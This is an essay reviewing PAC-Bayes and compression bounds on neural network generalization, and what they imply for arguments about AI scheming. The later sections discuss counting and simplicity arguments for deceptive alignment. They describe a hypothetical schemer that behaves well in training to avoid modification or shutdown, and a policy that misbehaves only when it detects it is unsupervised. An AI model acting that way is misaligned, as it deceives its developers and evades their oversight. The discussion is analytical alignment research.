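In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network. The bound was 16.1% error on a two-class version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) obtained a bound of 96.5% error on ImageNet, where guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. They called their bounds "far from tight".

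Wilson's main example comes from *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, a 2022 paper by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues that he also co-wrote. They start with random weights and restrict training to a small random subspace, so a short list of numbers determines the whole network. They then round those numbers to a few learned values and compress the list. The table gives their upper bounds on error, in percent.

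| Dataset | Error from guessing | Guarantee, prior fixed before any data | Guarantee, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10, which Wilson quotes as evidence that the bounds can be surprisingly tight, is much weaker evidence than it looks. Lotfi and colleagues obtained it by training a network on part of the training set, centring the prior on that network, and computing the bound from the remaining examples. This is legitimate because the prior doesn't depend on the examples that enter the bound, but nearly all the learning happened in forming the prior. Lotfi and colleagues show that such a bound is little more than a check on held-out data, and say that low validation error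 in the prior is "no explanation for generalization at all." The 58.2% bound is the relevant one for Wilson's argument. The small Inception network misclassified 14.25% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so even a good bound leaves much of its performance unexplained.

The bounds with a fixed prior vary with factors that should affect generalization. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the error bound was 100% at every subspace size. When they shuffled the pixels instead, a convolutional network lost its advantage over a fully connected one with the same 500,000 parameters. Training ResNet-18 with random batches or with the full training set gave nearly the same bound (74.7% and 75.3%), which supports Wilson's view that random batches are not essential for generalization.

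Language models need a modified bound because Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent examples and a loss with an upper limit. But the words in a text depend on one another, and the usual loss has no upper limit. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues overcame these problems in two 2024 papers and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters. He also reports that Marc Finzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that such bounds describe the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on.

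These are real advances, but they bear less on the overfitting puzzle than the image results do because, as Wilson notes, many language models are not overparameterized. If tokens (words or pieces of words) were independent and the loss lay between 0 and 1, the simple formula would give a gap of about 0.07 for an uncompressed model with a billion 16-bit parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The small Inception network, with 33 parameters per image, is a much harder case.

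### Simplicity in data and in networks

A simplicity prior gives useful guarantees only if the functions worth learning are simple. According to the no free lunch theorems, every learner does equally well on unseen examples when averaged over all possible labellings. Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost all of those labellings are incompressible noise, and that real datasets are very different. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image datasets, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, to well below the length random labels would need.

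They also tested whether networks share this preference for simplicity. In one experiment, they converted tables of data, such as airline delays and advertising clicks, into images by writing each column as a pixel, then trained a small convolutional network on them. Convolution is poorly suited to such data because neighbouring pixels have no special relation to each other. The networks still predicted well, and the bounds nearly matched their test error. So a general preference for compressible functions can account for most of the performance on some problems, though it falls far short of doing so on CIFAR-10.

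To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas built with addition, multiplication and integer division. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did. Wilson cites this as evidence that scale strengthens the simplicity bias, but the larger model had also learned more from its training text, which contains many simple sequences.

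The test with untrained models avoids that problem. Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2 with random weights generate sequences made from two symbols, and found that it produced repetitive sequences exponentially more often than irregular ones. Training on text strengthened this preference. This fits what Mingard and colleagues found in small networks, though repeating a symbol is a much simpler pattern than those a useful language model has to find.

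### Description or explanation

A bound computed from a trained network shows that the network is compressible, but not why training found a compressible network when so many others would have fitted the data. Wilson partly accepts this. He calls the bounds "descriptive", recommends studying the solutions that networks reach, and leaves open why larger networks have a stronger bias. But he also makes the stronger claim that the old frameworks formally explain generalization behaviour. If explaining generalization means identifying a property that guarantees it, the bounds do so wherever they are tight, but they don't identify what causes that property.

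Lotfi and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They write that they are "scratching the surface of explaining generalization," and they do not claim that a network must be compressible to generalize well. Wilson cites their paper among those whose bounds can tighten as models grow. In one of its experiments the bound does follow double descent, but the paper lists as a limitation that its bounds favour networks with fewer parameters, even though larger ones tend to do better in practice.

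Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025) make a more damaging criticism in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. They changed one training setting at a time and checked whether measures of generalization changed when test error did not. One popular measure, the path norm, adds up the strength of every route through a network's weights. For a ResNet-50 trained on small samples from FashionMNIST, it was around 100,000 with one optimizer and around 0.1 with another, while test error barely changed. It also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example. An older PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

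Some of these tests apply to the bounds Wilson relies on. Zhang and Louis broke down the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues and found that much of it came from the training error of the compressed network. That error was large, and it grew with the training set until it tracked the test error. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data, which is less worrying than it sounds because Lotfi and colleagues adjust the size of the subspace to suit each problem. The large training error is a serious problem because the original puzzle concerned networks that fit every training example, and this bound describes a compressed substitute that does not.

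Wilson replies to this general complaint that networks trained in small subspaces often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newer bounds for billion-parameter language models don't compress networks in this way. The second point answers the objection for those models, but it doesn't provide a tight bound for an interpolating image network.

The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's audit is itself a PAC-Bayes bound. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, which is also the success rate of guess and check. They estimated this probability with a Gaussian process. The bound ranked two-class versions of the three datasets correctly, rose steadily as they corrupted more labels, and followed the rate at which error fell with more data. Computing it doesn't require training a network, so it comes closer to an explanation than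 a file size does.

That success supports Wilson's claim that the classical framework is adequate, but the bound does not account for the optimizer, so it cannot explain the large gains that Das and colleagues obtained from a better training recipe. The Gaussian process also cannot capture feature learning, in which a network builds its own internal representation of the data. Finally, the guarantee applies to the average network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, whereas engineers deploy one that they have trained.

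### Simple in which language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Wilson answers that a compiler can translate between any two languages and typically takes a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside datasets of several terabytes. With a trillion examples, an extra kilobyte on its own would add only about 0.00005 to the gap. With the 50,000 examples of CIFAR-10, it raises the gap for an 8,000-bit network from 0.24 to 0.33. The network behind Lotfi and colleagues' best MNIST guarantee compresses to 0.38 kilobytes, so a compiler could easily be larger than the model. The guarantee is valid in any language chosen beforehand, but on small datasets its value depends heavily on that choice.

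Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a more fundamental version of this objection in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They cite Wilson's paper but argue that a soft preference prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem, as the earlier example of y = x³ illustrated. They ask "low complexity relative to what, and why" in response to Goldblum and colleagues' claim that data and networks are both biased toward low complexity.

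Their example resembles the cubic with three data points. It uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. Suppose a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits these points and predicts 0 at x = 0. The function f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits them but predicts 9. Each belongs to a family of just 361 functions, so counting hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either. PAC-Bayes gives no reason either, because transforming the prior and the posterior (the distribution Q) in the same reversible way leaves the divergence between them unchanged. Past success with simple functions cannot decide between them, because expecting that success to continue is another inductive bias.

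Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to what the learner already has access to, including its programming languages, libraries and stored data. They consider an idealized learner that weights all programs by their length given these resources, and prove that a rival can achieve a substantially lower logarithmic loss only if its code already contains information about the data that the idealized learner lacked. This justifies this weighting as a prior by what is achievable, without assuming that the world is simple.

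The theorem does not show that neural networks behave like this idealized learner, which no computer can run. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether networks favour all short programs, and what that would mean for practical training. Wilson already uses the Solomonoff prior, so the two papers largely agree on the mathematics, but they disagree about how much a theory of generalization must justify. Wilson needs only a prior that gives good bounds on the data people care about, whereas Ebtekar and colleagues want a reason to have expected such a prior to work.

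### What Wilson regards as distinctive

Wilson emphasizes representation learning most among the features that distinguish neural networks. A standard kernel method or polynomial combines fixed features φ(x) with learned weights w, giving wᵀφ(x). A neural network also learns the features, giving wᵀφ(x, v) with a large set of extra parameters v, and so learns which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle can give them similar internal representations. It can then predict a 60-degree rotation after seeing only angles far from 60 degrees. Other methods can also learn a similarity measure, but Wilson finds that neural networks do so relatively efficiently in high dimensions, for reasons he says are not entirely clear.

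Neural networks also handle an unusually wide range of tasks. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can even learn a new task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. Wilson cites a language model trained only to complete text that made competitive forecasts of numerical time series. He attributes this breadth to the low complexity that networks and real data share, so his explanation of this distinctive feature draws on his general theory.

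Mode connectivity has no obvious counterpart in the simple models Wilson uses elsewhere. In 2018, several groups trained networks from different random weights and found simple curves through parameter space that join the resulting solutions while keeping the training loss close to zero. Researchers had assumed that such solutions were isolated, with regions of high loss between them. The networks along a curve make different predictions on test data, so they represent different functions. Wilson notes one report of a similar effect in ensembles of decision trees, but regards the phenomenon as largely specific to deep learning. The discovery led researchers to average the weights of several networks to get a better one, which would make little sense if good solutions were isolated points.

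## What the view implies for arguments about AI alignment

Wilson's paper makes no claim about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Alignment researchers have argued about overfitting because one prominent argument for expecting dangerous AI closely resembles the old argument that large networks must overfit. They did not rely on Wilson's paper, so applying his account to their dispute is an inference.

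### The counting argument for scheming

The danger here is scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training as a means to goals its developers did not intend. Suppose an AI has a goal for the distant future and understands that it is in training. Almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now, because its developers would otherwise change it or shut it down. Good behaviour in training is therefore little evidence of what the AI's goal is.

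Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, built an argument on this in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, as did the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training without scheming, while a schemer can do well with any of a vast range of goals. In this sense, more of the models that do well are schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

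Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same counting argument predicts that networks always overfit, because a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything outside its training set. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function picked at random from those that get all 992 right would answer only about 1 in 19,999 of the other problems correctly, and real networks do far better.

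Networks can fit their training data and still generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on held-out data. The network reached near-perfect training accuracy, but its test accuracy was no better than chance. Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy, even though bad solutions lay close by in parameter space. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the networks with some property gives no evidence of how likely training is to produce one. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

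The failure of the overfitting argument can't support a number that low. It shows that training favours functions that carry over to new inputs of the same kind. But a schemer's good behaviour also carries over to such inputs, since it has the same reason to behave well on them. A schemer is not an overfitted model, so evidence against overfitting is at best indirect evidence against scheming.

### What to count

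Wilson's account explains why counting the functions that fit the training data is a poor way to predict generalization: his bounds depend on a function's prior weight, not on the number of alternatives. We can infer that a long list of goals that would lead to scheming is weak evidence that a model will scheme, until someone estimates how much weight those goals receive in training.

Yet the volume hypothesis, Wilson's own explanation of why networks generalize, is also a counting argument. His view therefore weakens arguments about scheming that count functions, but it still allows arguments that count parameter settings. Nobody knows whether schemers or non-schemers fill more of parameter space.

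Hubinger objects to Belrose and Pope on similar grounds, writing in a forum comment that their essay makes "a subtle but basic mathematical mistake" in reasoning about simplicity priors and counting arguments. On this view, one should count the programs or parameter settings that produce a function, not the functions themselves.

In the addition problem, suppose every program is 20,000 bits long and any bits it does not need can take any value. Storing the 992 answers one by one uses about 14,200 bits and leaves 5,800 free. If a routine for addition uses 1,000 bits, it leaves 19,000 free. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorize by more than 2^13,000 to one, and this count correctly predicts generalization.

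Counting programs thus amounts to preferring simple ones, because each bit a program does not need doubles the number of ways to write it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made this point and drew the worrying conclusion that a program that leaves its goal blank is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and that whatever bits happen to fill the blank become the goal.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to neural networks. Belrose "would be shocked" if the simplicity that networks favour had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, while Wilson thinks the two are related. Wilson agrees with Belrose and Pope that counting functions is misleading, but his paper also makes networks look more like the learners that program-counting arguments were designed for, so it helps their case less than it first appears to.

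*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, raises a problem for every such count, because the share of AI goals that are dangerous depends on how we describe the possibilities. The same problem arises if we ask how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle, which has no answer until we specify how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle.

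A critic in the comments replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any description, unless someone deliberately builds in specific information that favours them. The post's author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The critic agreed that almost all the work lies in figuring out how training changes the odds. Training on human writing and feedback builds in a great deal of specific information, so the question is whether that information favours the intended goal over other goals.

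### Intended goals, proxies and schemers

According to the simplicity argument for scheming, if training favors simple solutions, it should favor a schemer over a model with the intended goal. A schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, whereas the intended goal is specific and probably complicated.

Belrose and Pope also parody this argument. In their parody, an overfitted network can output a constant on every input outside its training set, which is simpler than generalizing, so training should favor overfitting. The parody fails because it doesn't count the whole program. The overfitted network must also store 992 answers, or else contain the addition routine and a rule for when to use it. Either way, the program is longer than the addition routine alone.

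The original argument must also include everything a schemer needs beyond its goal. That goal may be short, but the schemer must also recognize that it is in training, work out what its developers want and decide to provide it. Defenders of the argument answer that a very capable model will be able to plan and understand its situation anyway, so scheming adds little. The comparison is then between the length of the intended goal and the length of whatever extra reasoning connects an unrelated goal to good behaviour, and nobody has measured either. If a model has already learned a good concept of what its developers want, specifying the intended goal by pointing to that concept might take very few bits.

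Program length may also be the wrong quantity to penalize. Deception takes extra computation because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but the Solomonoff prior ignores running time. Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. This argument is weaker for current models that write out many steps before answering, because those steps don't have to fit into a single pass through the network.

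They also note that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. But networks learn their own measure of similarity, as Wilson emphasizes. Two inputs that differ by a few words may be far apart in a network's internal representation, in which case the change in behaviour would not be abrupt by that measure.

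A model can also learn a proxy, a goal that merely coincides with the intended one in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video-game levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. This is how a soft bias should work: the model favors the simpler rule until the data contradict it. But the fix worked because moving the coin made the agent's mistake visible. A competent schemer would behave well on the new training levels too, so adding more of them would not expose it.

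Belrose and Pope also doubt that there are goals to count. In the counting argument, training fills a "goal slot" that is separate from the machinery that pursues the goal. They think training is more likely to produce context-dependent habits, which people may later summarize as a goal. Belrose has since said that they did not mean to deny that some AIs will fit a description in terms of goals. If goals are only summaries of behaviour, counting them has the same flaw as counting functions. Habits can still carry over badly to new situations, so this objection applies more to deliberate scheming than to misaligned behaviour in general.

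### Why the bounds cannot decide

The formal half of Wilson's case does not show which of these solutions training will find. Suppose two policies (rules for choosing what to do) have the same training error on a million examples, but one compresses to 8,000 bits and the other to 8,100. At 95% confidence, the countable hypothesis bound limits the gap between training error and true error to about 5.3 percentage points for each policy, and the two limits differ by only about 0.03 points.

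A Bayesian learner whose prior halves with each extra bit would favour the shorter policy by 2^100 (about 10^30) to one. So a preference strong enough to decide the outcome hardly affects the guarantee. The choice of reference language could also reverse that preference, because a one-kilobyte compiler takes 8,000 bits, 80 times the difference between these two policies.

The main problem is that the guarantee covers only new data from the same source as the training data, and a tighter bound would not change that. Suppose one in every ten million inputs from that source contains a cue that the AI is no longer under supervision. A million training examples have about a 90% chance of not containing the cue. A policy that misbehaves only when it sees the cue has a true error of one in ten million, well within the bound, but it misbehaves every time if every input after deployment contains the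 cue.

Ordinary test sets have the same limitation when they come from the same source as the training data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that standard testing is therefore not enough to assure safety. Networks that perform equally well in training can compute their outputs in very different ways, and these differences may appear only in new circumstances.

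### What training seems to favour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also give a mechanism by which a simple but misaligned solution could beat an accurate one. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers models like neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same function. Each solution has an average loss on the data and a complexity λ, which is lower for flatter solutions. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. After n examples, the odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

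$$\ln \frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{accurate})} \approx (\lambda_{\text{accurate}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}})\,\ln n \;-\; (L_{\text{simple}} - L_{\text{accurate}})\,n$$

where L is the average loss. The advantage from simplicity grows with the logarithm of n, while the cost of inaccuracy grows with n itself, so the accurate solution wins eventually. But that can take a while. If the accurate solution has a λ that is higher by 10 and a loss that is lower by 0.001, the simple one is more probable until there are about 117,000 examples.

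The formula has a less reassuring implication for scheming, though this is an inference from their result. A successful schemer does as well in training as a model with the intended goal, so the difference in loss is zero and the second term disappears. More data of the same kind then only strengthens the preference for whichever model is simpler. With a difference of 10 in λ and a million examples, the odds are 10^60 to one in favor of the simpler model. These odds would favor the schemer unless the intended goal were the simpler of the two.

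The formula describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, though there is some evidence that the two behave alike. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalized and the more complex one memorized. The claim that misaligned solutions will be simpler rests on a separate argument that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut can comply with them on most training inputs. This argument is plausible, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not measure whether it holds.

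Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied how further training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They found that a model could learn to give bad advice on medicine alone, but only if they added a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general solution, which behaved badly across subjects, fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights and was more robust to noise in the weights. Wilson associates these kinds of properties with simple solutions, and here the more harmful solution had them. But because the training examples were themselves harmful, the experiment shows only that training can spread bad behaviour beyond its examples. It does not show that a preference for simplicity creates bad behaviour from good examples.

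Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, a search for short programs that explain the data. The best evidence comes from small networks whose inner workings researchers can analyze. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The transformer first memorized its training examples. Much later, when its training loss was already very low, it began to answer new problems correctly. By then it had learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle and to add them by combining angles.

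If this is typical, arguments about program length have some bearing on real networks. But researchers have found such clean algorithms in only a few cases, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect learned programs to often resemble collections of partial programs and heuristics. There is also no accepted definition of when a gradual change in a network's weights turns one program into another, and no one knows how gradient descent could search so efficiently when direct searches over programs take exponential time. Still, the modular addition network suggests a way past the limits of the bounds. Memorizing and adding gave the same answers on the training examples, but researchers could tell them apart by looking inside the network.

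Finally, a bias toward some finished solutions may not determine which one training reaches. Hubinger thought researchers understood these biases so poorly that he analysed two possibilities separately. With low path dependence, training produces much the same kind of model whatever route it takes. Wilson's volume argument fits this case. With high path dependence, the result depends on the route, so it could matter whether a model acquires the intended goal before it understands training well enough to scheme. Das and colleagues found that the starting weights mattered greatly under one training recipe but not under a better one, which suggests that neither case holds for all networks.
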